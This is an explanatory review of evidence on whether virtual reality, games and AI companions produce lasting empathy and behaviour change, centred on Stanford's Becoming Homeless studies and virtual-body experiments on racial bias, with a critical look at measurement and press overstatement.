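# Lasting behaviour change from virtual reality, games and AI designed to build empathy

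## Empathy, behaviour and what a lasting effect would look like

The best-known claim that a technology can build empathy comes from the filmmaker Chris Milk's 2015 TED talk, *How virtual reality can create the ultimate empathy machine*. Virtual reality (VR) surrounds the user with a computer-generated or filmed scene, usually through a headset that shifts the view as the head turns. Milk had helped make *Clouds Over Sidra*, a 360-degree film about a 12-year-old Syrian girl in a refugee camp in Jordan. He argued that a viewer in a headset sits on the same ground as Sidra, rather than watching her through a window as a television viewer does, and so empathises with her more deeply. He concluded that through this machine "we become more compassionate". Milk had shown the film at the World Economic Forum in Davos to people whose decisions affect millions of lives. He told the TED audience that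 it had affected them, but did not mention anything they had done as a result.

Facebook, the headset maker HTC and the United Nations put millions of dollars into programmes that use VR to promote empathy and social welfare, according to *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018). Other designers have pursued the same aim with games and with short online exercises in which people imagine someone else's life.

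Some people now make a similar claim about AI companions, which are chatbots used over time for friendship, emotional support or romance. Kevin Kelly suggested in *Robots Will Make Us Better Humans* (The Technium, 2022) that AI friends with unfailing patience and kindness could set an example and "elevate our own behavior". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Hannah Kerns in *Mustafa Suleyman Says AI Can Be Your Personal "Hype Man"* that the company's Copilot chatbot helps users be a bit more empathetic towards the person they are talking about.

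The word "empathy" covers several things that do not always occur together, so whether any of these tools changes how people treat one another depends first on what the word means.

### Kinds of empathy and kinds of imagining

Emotional empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. A nurse who can tell from a patient's clipped answers that he is frightened has cognitive empathy, whether or not she feels anything herself, and so does a skilled con artist who can read a victim. Rueda and Lara (2020) point out in *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* that most VR research uses this simple division. Emotional empathy needs to be divided further, into empathic concern, which is warmth and compassion towards the person who suffers, and personal distress, which is the onlooker's own discomfort.

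Perspective-taking means deliberately imagining a situation from another person's point of view, and it is the usual way to produce empathy on demand. Psychologists give the instruction in two forms, "imagine-other" and "imagine-self". In a 1997 experiment, Batson, Early and Salvarani played participants a radio interview with a person in serious need. They told one group to concentrate on how the person felt about what had happened (imagine-other), another to concentrate on how they themselves would feel in that situation (imagine-self), and a third to stay objective and detached. Both kinds of imagining produced more empathy than detachment did, but imagine-self also produced more personal distress. Lamm and colleagues later found much the same with videos of people in pain. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* reports that their viewers who imagined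 the other person's feelings reported less distress and more concern than those who imagined themselves in the scene.

The distinction matters for these technologies because both kinds of experience are called empathy machines. A simulation in which the user loses a job and then a home is close to an imagine-self exercise, with the computer supplying the details. *Clouds Over Sidra*, in which the viewer sits beside a girl who talks about her family, is closer to an imagine-other exercise.

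### Why empathy might lead to helping

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern creates a wish to help another person for that person's own sake. This is hard to test because a distressed onlooker may also help just to make the unpleasant sight stop. Batson therefore gave some participants an easy way to leave. Because the victim would go on suffering, leaving would satisfy only those who wanted to end their own discomfort. Participants with strong empathic concern tended to help even when they could easily have left.

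Another of Batson's findings is closer to what designers of empathy tools hope for. In experiments described by Herrera and colleagues, participants who took the perspective of one member of a stigmatised group, such as a person with AIDS or a convicted criminal, afterwards reported more positive attitudes towards the whole group. If that holds in general, a well-made story about one refugee could improve attitudes towards refugees.

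But another of Batson's experiments should worry anyone who builds imagine-self simulations. In Batson, Lishner and colleagues' *As you would have them do unto you*, participants could assign themselves and another participant to two tasks, one clearly more desirable. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did little to make them give up the better task. Imagining how the other person felt increased both empathy and moral action, according to the summary in *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, which adds that the effect of each kind of imagining depends on the type of task. To favour the other person, participants had to give up something they wanted, which few empathy questionnaires require.

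### Why it might not

Distress at another person's suffering can make people focus on their own feelings. *Empathy is not so perfect!* gives the example of being overwhelmed by sharing the grief and fear of a patient with a new cancer diagnosis. Someone in that state has a reason to relieve the patient's suffering and an equally good reason to avoid the patient. Making a simulation more harrowing may therefore increase distress rather than concern for others, and a viewer who leaves in tears could be feeling either.

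People also share the emotions of relatives, friends and those who look like them more readily than the emotions of strangers. For this reason, Rueda and Lara argue that moral improvement should not rely on emotional empathy alone. When two groups compete, people are more likely to feel pleasure than concern at an outsider's misfortune. A person could therefore become more empathetic overall and still treat some people worse, for instance by siding more strongly with a friend in a quarrel.

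Perspective-taking can even backfire. Herrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Pierce and colleagues in which people who took the perspective of a competitor then behaved more unethically. A plausible reason is that they imagined the competitor's schemes. Simulations of illness and disability can backfire too. In one, participants listened for 15 minutes to intrusive, distracting sounds meant to imitate schizophrenia, and their attitudes towards people with schizophrenia got worse. In another, participants whose eyes were covered to imitate blindness felt concern, but they also came away with misinformation and firmer stereotypes.

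None of this refutes Batson. It does mean that a rise in empathy, even a real one, cannot stand in for evidence about conduct.

### A ladder of outcomes

Studies of empathy tools measure very different things under similar names, so it helps to rank these measures by how closely they reflect the way a person treats others in daily life. A driver, for example, might watch a short VR film about a wheelchair user stranded by a car that blocks a pavement ramp.

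| Outcome | What researchers record | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reported feeling | Ratings of sympathy, compassion and the like | Says the film moved him |
| Attitude | Agreement with statements about a group or policy | Agrees that blocked ramps are a serious problem |
| Intention | What the person expects to do | Says he will never block one |
| Act within the session | A signature, a gift or help that researchers observe | Signs a petition for stricter fines on his way out |
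| Act in ordinary life | Conduct outside the study | Late for work the next Tuesday, parks across a ramp |

The driver may not have lied. Signing the petition took ten seconds, in front of the people who had just shown him the film and clearly hoped he would sign. Parking elsewhere would have taken him five more minutes on a bad morning, with nobody from the study watching. A research team that stopped measuring after the petition would report success on all four measures.

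The top three rows of the table are self-report outcomes, based on what participants say about themselves. The other two are behavioural outcomes, and the last is also a field outcome, the kind that the moral claims about VR and AI companions are really about. Field outcomes are the most expensive to collect and the noisiest, because many things besides the film affect how a person behaves during a week.

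Behaviour can also change without a change in self-report. Herrera and colleagues report that in a study by Rosenberg, Baughman and Bailenson, the experimental group helped more than the control group, although the two groups did not differ in how much they said they intended to help. A questionnaire that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, still defend self-report for measuring emotions that people feel at that moment, because such reports often track behaviour better than physiological measures do and can separate concern from distress. They are more wary of asking people how they would feel in a hypothetical case, which people often predict badly.

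### Measuring whether a change lasts

A follow-up is a measurement taken days, weeks or months after the intervention has ended, and it needs a comparison group that still hasn't had the intervention. Suppose volunteers rate their concern for homeless people at 4.0 on a seven-point scale before a VR session, 5.0 straight afterwards and 4.6 two months later. If a comparison group that never wore the headset also went from 4.0 to 4.6, because a hard winter had put homelessness in the news, then none of the session's effect has lasted, even though the volunteers kept more than half of their gain. The lasting effect is the gap between the groups at the later date, and researchers can no longer measure it if they let the comparison group try the headset once the first results are in. Dropout can also distort the result, because if the people whom the session annoyed ignore the second survey, the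 answers of those who remain will make the effect look more lasting than it was.

Long follow-ups were rare in the early research. Before their own eight-week study, Herrera and colleagues found no perspective-taking study that had followed participants for more than one or two weeks, and the shorter follow-ups had mixed results. In one experiment, participants who cut down a virtual tree in a headset still reported stronger environmental intentions a week later, while the effect had worn off among those who had imagined the act or watched a video of it. In another project, participants who took on the body of a cow or a coral reported a closer bond with nature than people who had watched a video, but that advantage had faded a week later.

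### What was compared with what

The choice of control group can decide the result, as it did in research on perspective-taking. McAuliffe and colleagues pooled 177 comparisons from 85 papers in which participants learned about a real person in distress. Participants were told to imagine how the person felt, to imagine themselves in the person's place, or to stay objective, or were given no instructions. Those who tried to imagine reported more empathic concern than those who tried to stay objective. This gap arose because the instructions to stay objective lowered concern below the level reported with no instructions, while the instructions to imagine did not significantly raise it above that level. For half a century, psychologists had read the gap as a sign that perspective-taking raises empathy.

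*Empathy*, a plain-language account of the work by co-author McCullough (2019), gives an optimistic reading alongside the pessimistic one: people may take a sufferer's perspective so readily that an instruction to do so adds nothing. The result is firmer for imagine-other than for imagine-self instructions, because the team found only three studies that compared imagine-self with no instructions, too few to pool. It also covers only reported feelings. There is some evidence that people can exceed their default with effort, since two research groups found that compassion training increased helping relative to other kinds of training.

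That last comparison used an active control, which is a group that does something of similar length and effort without the ingredient under test. Without one, a study can show that an activity had an effect but not which part of the activity caused it. Hailpern and colleagues built a program that garbled users' typing to imitate aphasia, a language impairment. Its users reported more empathy than people who had not used it. The garbling may have caused the difference, or perhaps any fifteen minutes spent on the subject would have had the same effect.

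Testing Milk's claim requires a stricter comparison, between the headset and an ordinary screen showing the same film. Rueda and Lara collect several such tests. Archer and Finger, with 180 participants, found that both the headset and the desktop version produced more empathy than a text, with no significant difference between the two. Bang and Yildirim found no substantial difference between a headset and a desktop computer for a documentary about solitary confinement, but one study of *Clouds Over Sidra* itself favoured the headset. Together, these tests suggest that VR produces more empathy than a text but usually little more than a monitor, though most of the samples were small and nearly all consisted of students or other young people.

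### The size of a difference, and whether it is real

To compare results across different scales, researchers use an effect size. The common one here is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A preregistered experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues cite supplies real figures. Participants without instructions rated their empathy at 5.67 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.07. Participants who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07, with a standard deviation of 1.28. If the groups were about equal in size, the sum runs as follows:

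- Difference between the averages: 5.67 − 5.07 = 0.60
- Combined spread: √((1.07² + 1.28²) / 2) ≈ 1.18
- Cohen's d: 0.60 / 1.18 ≈ 0.51

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.51 means the average person in the first group scores higher than about 69% of the second. The two groups still overlap heavily, and d does not measure how long the difference lasts or how much it matters to anyone outside the laboratory.

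Small samples make such figures unreliable. The VR studies that preceded Herrera and colleagues' work averaged fewer than 30 participants per condition. With 30 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach a d of about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect is 0.2, every study of that size that finds a significant benefit overstates it by a factor of at least two and a half. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, so readers see the overstated effects.

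Preregistration, a public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analyses made before anyone sees the data, helps with the related problem of selective reporting. A team that measures five outcomes at four dates has twenty chances of a lucky result. If the tool does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Outcomes in a real study are correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a reader who sees only the successful measure can't tell how many others the team tried. A preregistration shows which outcome the team chose in advance as its main test.

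A preregistered result can still be due to chance or to some peculiarity of one laboratory's volunteers. To check, someone has to repeat the study, preferably a different team with a larger sample, and publish the result whatever it is. The second estimate is more reliable than the first because nobody selected it for being large.

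## Becoming Homeless: a virtual reality experience followed for eight weeks

Researchers at Stanford University's Virtual Human Interaction Lab tried to fix two weaknesses of the early VR studies, small samples and follow-ups of only about a week. Fernanda Herrera, then a graduate student, Jeremy Bailenson, a professor of communication, and three colleagues ran two experiments with a simulation called *Becoming Homeless*. In the first, they followed 117 people for eight weeks. In the second, they used 439 people to compare the headset with three cheaper ways of learning about homelessness, but took all measurements on the day of the session.

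### The apartment, the car and the bus

The user sits in a chair with the headset on, looks around by turning the head or leaning, and selects objects by looking at them and clicking a mouse. In the first scene, the user has lost a job, the rent is due, and the user must search an apartment for things to sell. Selling them doesn't raise enough, and the landlord evicts the user.

In the second scene the user lives in a car and looks for a toothbrush while getting ready for the night. A siren sounds, and a police officer discovers that someone is living there. The city forbids living in cars in public places, so the police impound the car. The last scene takes place on a night bus, which the user rides for warmth and shelter. One man may come unpleasantly close and another may try to steal the user's backpack, while other homeless passengers are friendly and talk about their lives. Herrera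 and colleagues adapted these events from interviews with homeless people in the area and from *Hotel 22*, a documentary about people who shelter on buses at night.

The lab released the simulation to the public in 2017. According to its download page, Stanford Virtual Human Interaction Lab's *Becoming Homeless* (2017), it is meant to counter the belief that people lose their homes because of who they are and the choices they make. The plot suits that purpose. Users make choices throughout, but none changes the course of the story, so every user loses the apartment. The public version takes seven minutes, while the task in the experiments took about 15, according to the paper.

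### Headset against printed story

For the eight-week experiment, the team recruited 130 people, mostly young (the average age was 23), and offered each a $100 gift card for completing all four parts. The team randomly assigned them either to wear the headset or to read the same story in print, written in the first person, with instructions to imagine it happening to them. Both groups therefore imagined themselves in the story, and only the medium differed. The team emailed surveys after two, four and eight weeks, and dropped the 13 people who missed a survey or had technical trouble. Keeping 90% of participants for two months is very good, so dropout is a minor worry here.

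Straight after the session, the headset group reported more empathy than the readers (5.29 against 4.80 on a seven-point scale) and more personal distress (4.75 against 4.40). Participants then read about Proposition A, a real proposal to increase affordable housing in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researcher gave them a petition in its favour, with a reminder that the proposal would raise their taxes, and left the room. In the headset group, 49 of 60 people (82%) signed, compared with 35 of 57 readers (61%). Yet the two groups had expressed almost the same support for the proposal, 4.07 and 4.09 on a five-point scale. Elsewhere the paper gives the group sizes as 61 and 56, without explaining the mismatch.

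A difference of 20 percentage points in something people did is a better result than most empathy tools can offer, but people signed the petition during the session, minutes after the headset came off. Participants learned eight weeks later that the petition was not real. They believed it was real when they signed, so signing is still a fair measure of behaviour. The researchers did not record whether anybody voted for the proposal, volunteered or gave to a shelter in the following weeks. They did invite participants to donate up to $10 of their payment to a homeless shelter at the end of the session. The headset group offered $6.02 on average and the readers $5.44, a difference that was not significant.

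### What lasted

The follow-up surveys covered attitudes to homeless people, using statements such as "Our society does not do enough to help homeless people", along with empathy and several other measures. These are the averages for the two main ones:

| Measure and group | Same day | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, headset | 6.56 | 6.54 | 6.40 | 6.35 |
| Attitudes, printed story | 6.39 | 5.98 | 6.00 | 6.07 |
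| Empathy, headset | 5.29 | 4.90 | 4.87 | 4.99 |
| Empathy, printed story | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.53 | 4.43 |

Attitudes became less favourable in both groups, but more slowly in the headset group, and the difference between the two curves was significant (p = 0.033). This is the paper's main lasting result, but the effect was small by week eight, when the gap was 0.28 points (Cohen's d of about 0.2). Nearly all of the headset group's advantage arose in the first two weeks, when the readers' average fell by 0.41 and the headset group's barely changed. The readers' average then rose slightly while the headset group's kept falling, so the gap halved between week two and week eight. At that rate it would have closed about six weeks later.

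The team didn't measure attitudes before the session. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair on average, but nobody can tell whether either group had a better opinion of homeless people after two months than before the session. Both groups in this experiment also did perspective-taking, so it can show that the headset did better than the printed story over eight weeks, but not that it did better than no perspective-taking at all.

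Herrera and colleagues report that the difference in empathy had gone by the first follow-up, meaning that it was no longer statistically significant at two weeks or later. However, the average gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.33 at two weeks but stood at 0.56 by eight weeks, when a simple comparison of the two groups would be significant. Their statistical model, as they describe it, tested whether the groups' trends over time diverged, and trends can run in parallel while a gap remains. The later ratings are also hard to interpret, because the questions asked how softhearted, touched, sympathetic or compassionate people had felt during the session, and after two months people were answering from memory. One favourable date out of three, on a measure whose meaning has shifted, seems to me too little to overturn the paper's conclusion, though an enthusiast could argue that the result on empathy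 is stronger than the paper suggests.

The headset showed little advantage on the other measures. Participants rated how "evolved" the average homeless person was on the Ascent of Man scale, a picture of an ape turning by stages into a human, scored from 0 to 100. The groups started level, but by week eight the headset group's rating was 91.4 and the printed-story group's was 87.2. The researchers call this divergence significant, although its p-value of 0.051 is just outside the usual threshold. The groups never differed in how close they felt to homeless people. At four weeks the researchers asked about a second housing proposal, Measure B, and found a difference they describe as marginal. In their discussion, they go further and write that support for such proposals had fallen significantly among the readers, but the readers' average support was 4.09 for Proposition A and 4.14 for Measure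 B.

Participants also wrote two letters, one to an elected official at two weeks and one to a friend at eight. Software scored each letter in seven ways, including its length and its share of emotional words. In the first letter, headset users wrote "we", "us" and "our" more often (2.1% of words against 1.4%, p = 0.046), which the team took as a sign that these participants saw themselves as part of the solution. None of the seven scores differed in the second letter. With seven scores, one could easily differ by chance, so the pronoun result deserves little weight.

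### The packet of statistics

For the second experiment, the team recruited students and also took a tent to museums, schools and senior centres to find participants. The participants were aged 15 to 88, and the team randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups repeated the headset and printed-story conditions. A third played the same interactive story on a 39-inch television screen with a keyboard and mouse. The fourth did no perspective-taking and instead read a packet of facts about homelessness in the Bay Area, with graphs, maps and figures on its causes.

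| Group | Signed the petition | Reported empathy (1 to 7) | Donation offered, out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 98 of 115 (85%) | 5.16 | $8.00 |
| Desktop | 75 of 113 (66%) | 5.21 | $8.20 |
| Printed story | 66 of 104 (63%) | 5.31 | $7.86 |
| Information | 80 of 107 (75%) | 4.79 | $7.63 |

The headset again produced more signatures than the printed story, by a similar margin. It also produced more than the desktop version, which had the same scenes, tasks and choices. This is the best evidence in the paper that immersion itself makes a difference, and it concerns behaviour, unlike most earlier comparisons between headsets and screens. In the first experiment the headset group reported more empathy, but this time the three groups that took a homeless person's perspective reported about the same amount. Donations didn't differ either, though this measure could hardly have shown an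 advantage, because 70% of participants offered the full $10.

Headset users signed more often than people who had read the information packet, but the difference was not significant. If a few pages of statistics can produce nearly as many signatures, a charity or school needs a good reason to buy headsets. The result also undermines the idea that the simulation works through empathy. Packet readers reported the least empathy and the least closeness to homeless people of any group, yet they signed more often than those who had read the story or played it on a screen. Across the three perspective-taking groups, 72% signed, slightly below the 75% of packet readers. Herrera and colleagues think it unlikely that empathy produced the signatures, and suggest that greater awareness of the problem or a wish to look good may have done so instead.

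The headset may still be more effective than the packet, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was about 10 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 21 points. The data are therefore consistent with the headset doing no better than the packet, or beating it by as much as it beat the story. Finding out which is true would take about 250 people in each group, more than twice as many as the study had.

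A group that received nothing would also have helped, because without one we can't tell which activities changed how many people signed the housing petition. If three quarters of participants would have signed anyway, the headset raised signing by ten points, the packet did nothing, and the printed story and desktop version each lowered it by about ten points. If only half would have signed anyway, all four activities raised signing. The paper acknowledges that it lacked such a group.

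Some of the headset's advantage may also come from disappointment among volunteers who didn't get to use it. The Stanford Daily's *Virtual Human Interaction Lab uses virtual reality to foster empathy* (2016) described a student who went into the data-collection tent expecting VR, got the statistics packet and left disappointed. Such volunteers might be less willing to sign something for the researchers. But disappointment can't explain the whole advantage, since the packet's readers, presumably the most disappointed, signed more often than the people who got an interactive game.

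The one hint of harm was that headset users rated homeless people as slightly less "evolved" than desktop users did (88.5 against 92.2), though the difference fell short of statistical significance. The team suspects the cause was the bus scene, in which a passenger invades the user's personal space. In a headset, this can feel like harassment by one of the people the user is supposed to sympathise with, rather than part of the plot, as it would on a television.

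### From the paper to the press release

Stanford News' *Virtual reality can help make people more compassionate compared to other media*, the university's own account, describes "two 2-month-long studies" with more than 560 participants. The researchers followed only the 117 people in the first experiment for two months. They saw the other 439, almost four fifths of the total, once. The article also omits the information group, which provided the comparison least favourable to VR. It gives the signing rate among readers in the first experiment as 67%, but the paper's counts give 61%, so the error understates VR's effect.

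In the same article, Herrera says that VR produces more empathy and prosocial behaviour immediately and over time, and Bailenson says that the research offers "longitudinal evidence that VR changes attitudes and behaviors". The evidence on attitudes was longitudinal, but the evidence on behaviour, the signatures and donations, came from a single afternoon. The lab goes further on its download page, where it says that VR changes helping behaviour more than other perspective-taking exercises do and that "the effect lasts months afterward".

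Other outlets repeated these claims. The World Economic Forum's *Virtual reality can make you more empathetic* (2018) repeated the claim about two two-month studies. Stanford's Scope blog wrote that participants were more likely to sign the petition after the study was over. Pacific Standard's *Virtual Reality Can Increase Empathy for the Homeless* reported that headset users signed significantly more often than the other groups, but they did not sign significantly more often than the information group. Even *Rethinking Immersive Virtual Reality and Empathy* (2021), an academic paper that criticises empathy as a goal for VR, places the petition four weeks after the session. Someone who learned about the research from any of these would think it had shown a lasting change in behaviour.

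Sources disagree about the size of the second experiment. The Stanford Daily wrote in 2016 that the lab was testing about 1,000 people under the same four conditions, and the Stanford Virtual Human Interaction Lab's research page, *Empathy and Perspective Taking*, still lists approximately 1,000 participants. The published paper puts the number recruited at 452. The larger figure may have been a target that the lab never reached, but neither the lab's page nor the paper explains the difference.

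Herrera told Stanford News that some participants emailed her long afterwards to say they had become more involved in the issue. One, she said, had befriended a homeless person and wrote again when that person found a home. Nobody asked the group that read a printed story for similar accounts, so the emails don't show whether virtual reality changed behaviour more than the story did.

### A day as Steve or James

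Two months before the homelessness paper appeared, members of the same lab published a stricter test of whether VR makes people kinder to someone they then deal with directly. For *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (2018), van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, analyses and rules for excluding participants. They expected people who had lived a day as another student in VR to treat that student more generously.

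The 180 participants were undergraduates. Those in the two perspective-taking groups put on a headset and became "Steve" or "James", whom they believed to be a real student at their university. They saw their new body in a dorm-room mirror, unpacked a suitcase, gave a class presentation about themselves using bullet points on Steve's or James's life, and exercised at a gym. Afterwards, all participants played games for "lab dollars" that they expected to exchange for real money. In one perspective-taking group, 52 people played with the student they had just been. In the other, 65 people played with the other student, so someone who had been James played with Steve. The remaining 63 participants were an active control group, who had also worn a headset but had walked around a virtual copy of the laboratory.

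In the dictator game, the participant receives 10 lab dollars and decides how many to give to the partner, who has no say. In the trust game, a first player hands over any part of 10 lab dollars, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played both roles. A third game, which had no money in it, tested coordination: participants kept a hoop around a moving ball for as much of a minute as they could, believing that their partner had recorded the ball's movements. The averages, worked out from the paper's regression results, were as follows:

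| Outcome | Control | Had been this partner | Had been the other student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in the dictator game (of 10) | 3.57 | 3.12 | 2.92 |
| Entrusted to the partner (of 10) | 6.00 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| Returned to the partner (of 30) | 11.86 | 12.02 | 11.60 |
| Seconds with the ball in the hoop | 43.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

None of the differences from the control group was significant, and most favoured the control group. The dictator game gives the most informative result. For people who had been their own partner, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 lab dollars less than the control group to 0.3 more. The top of that range equals a Cohen's d of about 0.15, so even a conventionally small increase in generosity looks unlikely. The trust game result is less precise and does not rule out a small or moderate benefit.

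Participants who had experienced the day as their partner were, however, more likely to say that they were trying to see the world through that partner's eyes. This effect depended on how strongly they had felt present in the virtual scenes. Spending the day as James had no detectable effect on participants' reported efforts to take Steve's perspective, and warmth and compassion towards the partner did not increase. These results are discouraging for the idea that experiencing one person's perspective will make users more considerate in general.

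The experiment by van Loon and colleagues doesn't contradict the petition result. Steve and James were not in trouble, and a day of unpacking and exercise gave participants no reason to hand over money. Van Loon and colleagues also concede that players may have seen the games as a contest despite the neutral wording, and they chose their sample size without calculating how many people they needed. Still, the two papers fit a pattern in which the headset increased signatures but made no detectable difference when participants had to give up their own money.

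### How much people move

Anyone who stares straight ahead in a headset will miss what happens to either side. In a follow-up to the homelessness paper, Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab divided a large sample into "high movers", who explored the scenes, and "low movers", who tended not to turn their heads. The lab reports that the low movers helped the homeless no more than a control group that did no VR, while the high movers helped substantially more than both. It concludes that VR has to be "done properly" to cause empathy.

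That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because participants chose how much to look around, while the headsets were assigned at random. People who already cared about homelessness, or were more conscientious, would probably explore more and sign more even if exploring had no effect. A fair test would compare the high movers with equally curious people in the control group, but the researchers couldn't identify those people because they had no headsets to track. An experiment could answer the question by randomly giving some users a version in which the story doesn't continue until they turn and look.

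*Choice and Pro-Social Behavior* (Stickells, 2018), an undergraduate thesis from the same department with Bailenson as adviser, was an attempt to replicate the homelessness result. Some participants chose the skin tone of their virtual hands, some had hands assigned to them and some had no hands. Helping did not differ significantly between the people who took a homeless person's perspective in VR and the control group, and the movement data did not predict who helped.

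### Attempts to find it again

The lab had more success with the petition in another study. In *Effect of Virtual Reality Perspective-Taking on Related and Unrelated Contexts*, Mado, Herrera and colleagues (2021) gave some participants the homelessness simulation, some a simulation of ocean acidification, and some no VR. Those who did the homelessness simulation again signed a petition supporting the homeless at a significantly higher rate than the control group. This adds the no-VR comparison that the 2018 paper lacked, but not an active control.

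Oddly, the ocean simulation in the same experiment also raised empathy for homeless people above the control group's level, while the homelessness simulation did not raise empathy for the ocean. The researchers treat this as partial support for the idea that empathy grows with practice, like a muscle, and can then extend to other causes. Another possibility is that people who have just enjoyed an unusual experience in a laboratory give warmer answers to whatever questions they are asked next.

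In the doctoral thesis *Effect of imagine-self and imagine-other virtual reality perspective taking tasks*, Herrera (2020) told some participants to stay objective during the VR experience. They reported about as much concern as participants told to imagine themselves or the other person in the situation, and they helped about as often when helping took little effort. When helping took more effort, they helped less than both other groups, and people told to imagine themselves did more than those told to imagine the other person. An easy act such as signing a petition may therefore need very little perspective-taking, which is consistent with the high signing rate among readers of the statistics packet. The thesis also suggests that measuring a harder act would reveal differences that a petition does not.

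All of this work comes from one university, and most of it from one laboratory. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the *Becoming Homeless* experiment with a behavioural outcome, or of the eight-week follow-up. The closest outside test, *Homelessness in Virtual Reality* (Marinucci and Riva, 2025), used a different simulation, a 360-degree video. Its 210 participants took the perspective of either a homeless or a housed person, in a headset or on a monitor. Those who took the homeless person's perspective felt more excluded, and that feeling was associated with less negative attitudes and stronger intentions to act charitably. The effects were still present nine days later and were stronger for people who had worn the headset. This supports the Stanford finding on attitudes, though over a much shorter period. The study did not measure whether participants acted on their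 charitable intentions.

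## White participants in a Black virtual body

Other experiments give users a different virtual body and depend little on story, unlike *Becoming Homeless*. White volunteers look down and see a Black body that moves as they do. Researchers then measure whether the volunteers' automatic reactions to Black people have changed. In one experiment, a difference remained a week later, which is rare in research on prejudice.

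### How a virtual body comes to feel like one's own

The technique grew out of the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a volunteer's real hand from view, places a rubber hand on the table where the real one could plausibly be, and strokes both at the same time. Volunteers often start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The illusion tends to fail if the strokes are out of sync, or if the rubber hand points in a direction no real hand could.

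Virtual reality extends this to the whole body. The headset shows a life-sized virtual body exactly where the volunteer's real one is, so she sees it in place of her own when she looks down. She wears a motion-tracking suit that lets the virtual limbs copy hers in real time, and a virtual mirror shows her the face and whole figure moving with her. Mel Slater's group at the University of Barcelona did much of this research. In *Racial Bias and Virtual Embodiment*, Slater (2013) describes the odd result that the body feels like yours even though you don't recognise it as yours.

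Participants can feel that a virtual body is their own without believing that their real body has changed. Researchers measure this illusion with a questionnaire that asks, for example, how much people agree that the body in the mirror felt like theirs. There is also some physical evidence. In one experiment, men who were given a young girl's virtual body had a marked drop in heart rate when they saw it attacked, but not when they watched from outside the body. White participants have usually reported about as much ownership of a Black body, or even a purple one, as of a White one.

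*Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body* (Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater, 2016) suggests that this could affect prejudice because people absorb negative associations with Black people from the media over a lifetime, but mostly think well of themselves. Seeing themselves with Black skin would give them striking new evidence connecting "Black" with "me", and so with the good things they associate with themselves. If this is right, people with high self-esteem should change the most. The Barcelona group later measured self-esteem and found that it made no difference, but it varied too little among the volunteers for a fair test.

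### From reaction times to a bias score

Nearly all of these studies use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer sorting task. Faces and words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each with one of two keys as fast as possible. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words such as "joy", and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words such as "agony". Another round swaps the pairings. Someone who more readily associates Black people with unpleasant things will be slower in the swapped round.

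Marini and Casile (2022), in *I can see my virtual body in a mirror*, set out how the times become a score. They discarded responses faster than 350 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds. For each error they substituted the average time of the correct responses in that round plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds. They then divided the difference between the two rounds' averages by the spread of that person's times across both rounds. For example:

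- Average time when White faces share a key with pleasant words: 700 ms
- Average time when Black faces share a key with pleasant words: 850 ms
- Spread (standard deviation) of all the times: 250 ms
- Score: (850 − 700) / 250 = 0.6

Scores run from −2 to 2, and a positive score means a preference for White people. By convention, 0.15 is a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Volunteers in these experiments typically started between 0.5 and 0.6.

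Psychologists disagree about what the score means. Rothermund and Wentura suggest that people quickly pair things that stand out. In most countries a sitar is more unusual than a piano, and unpleasant words are more noticeable than pleasant ones, so people may quickly sort sitars with unpleasant words without disliking sitars. If this account is right, a session in a Black body might lower the score just by making Black faces seem less unusual. Practice also tends to lower people's scores the second time they take the test.

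### A rise at Stanford and a fall in Barcelona

In the first experiment, Groom, Bailenson and Nass (2009), at Stanford, gave participants a Black or a White virtual body for little more than a minute and placed them in a job interview. Those with the Black body afterwards showed more implicit bias than those with the White one. The virtual body copied only the participants' head movements, so the illusion of owning it was probably weak. The Barcelona researchers considered the interview a more important explanation for the result, since racial bias is common in hiring.

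Their own first experiment, in 2013, had nothing of that kind. In *Putting yourself in the skin of a black avatar*, Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues divided 60 White women into four groups of 15. One group had a Black body, one a White body and one a purple body. The fourth had no virtual body, but saw a Black figure in the mirror that moved out of step with them. The women spent 12 minutes in an empty room, where six White and six Black characters eventually walked past. They took the IAT about three days beforehand and again straight afterwards, and the average score fell only in the group with the Black body. The purple body was a useful control, because its result suggests that merely having a strange body doesn't lower the score.

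In their 2016 experiment, Banakou and colleagues tested whether the change would last. Participants spent five minutes getting used to the virtual body, then followed a virtual Tai Chi teacher for ten minutes. They had one, two or three of these sessions over several days, and took the IAT one week before the first session and one week after the last. The average score before the first session was 0.59. In the final test, it was 0.36 among women who had been in the Black body and 0.60 among those who had been in the White one.

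That is a large difference. Calculated from the averages and standard errors, Cohen's d is about 0.8, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.08 to 0.40 points. Only 30 of the 90 participants had the Black body, though, so the evidence is weaker than the total makes it look. Another 30 had the White body in the same experiment. The other 30 all had a White body in a second experiment, which tested whether the teacher's ethnicity mattered and found no detectable difference. Across both experiments, bias also fell as the number of sessions rose, whichever body the women had, so some of the improvement was unrelated to skin colour.

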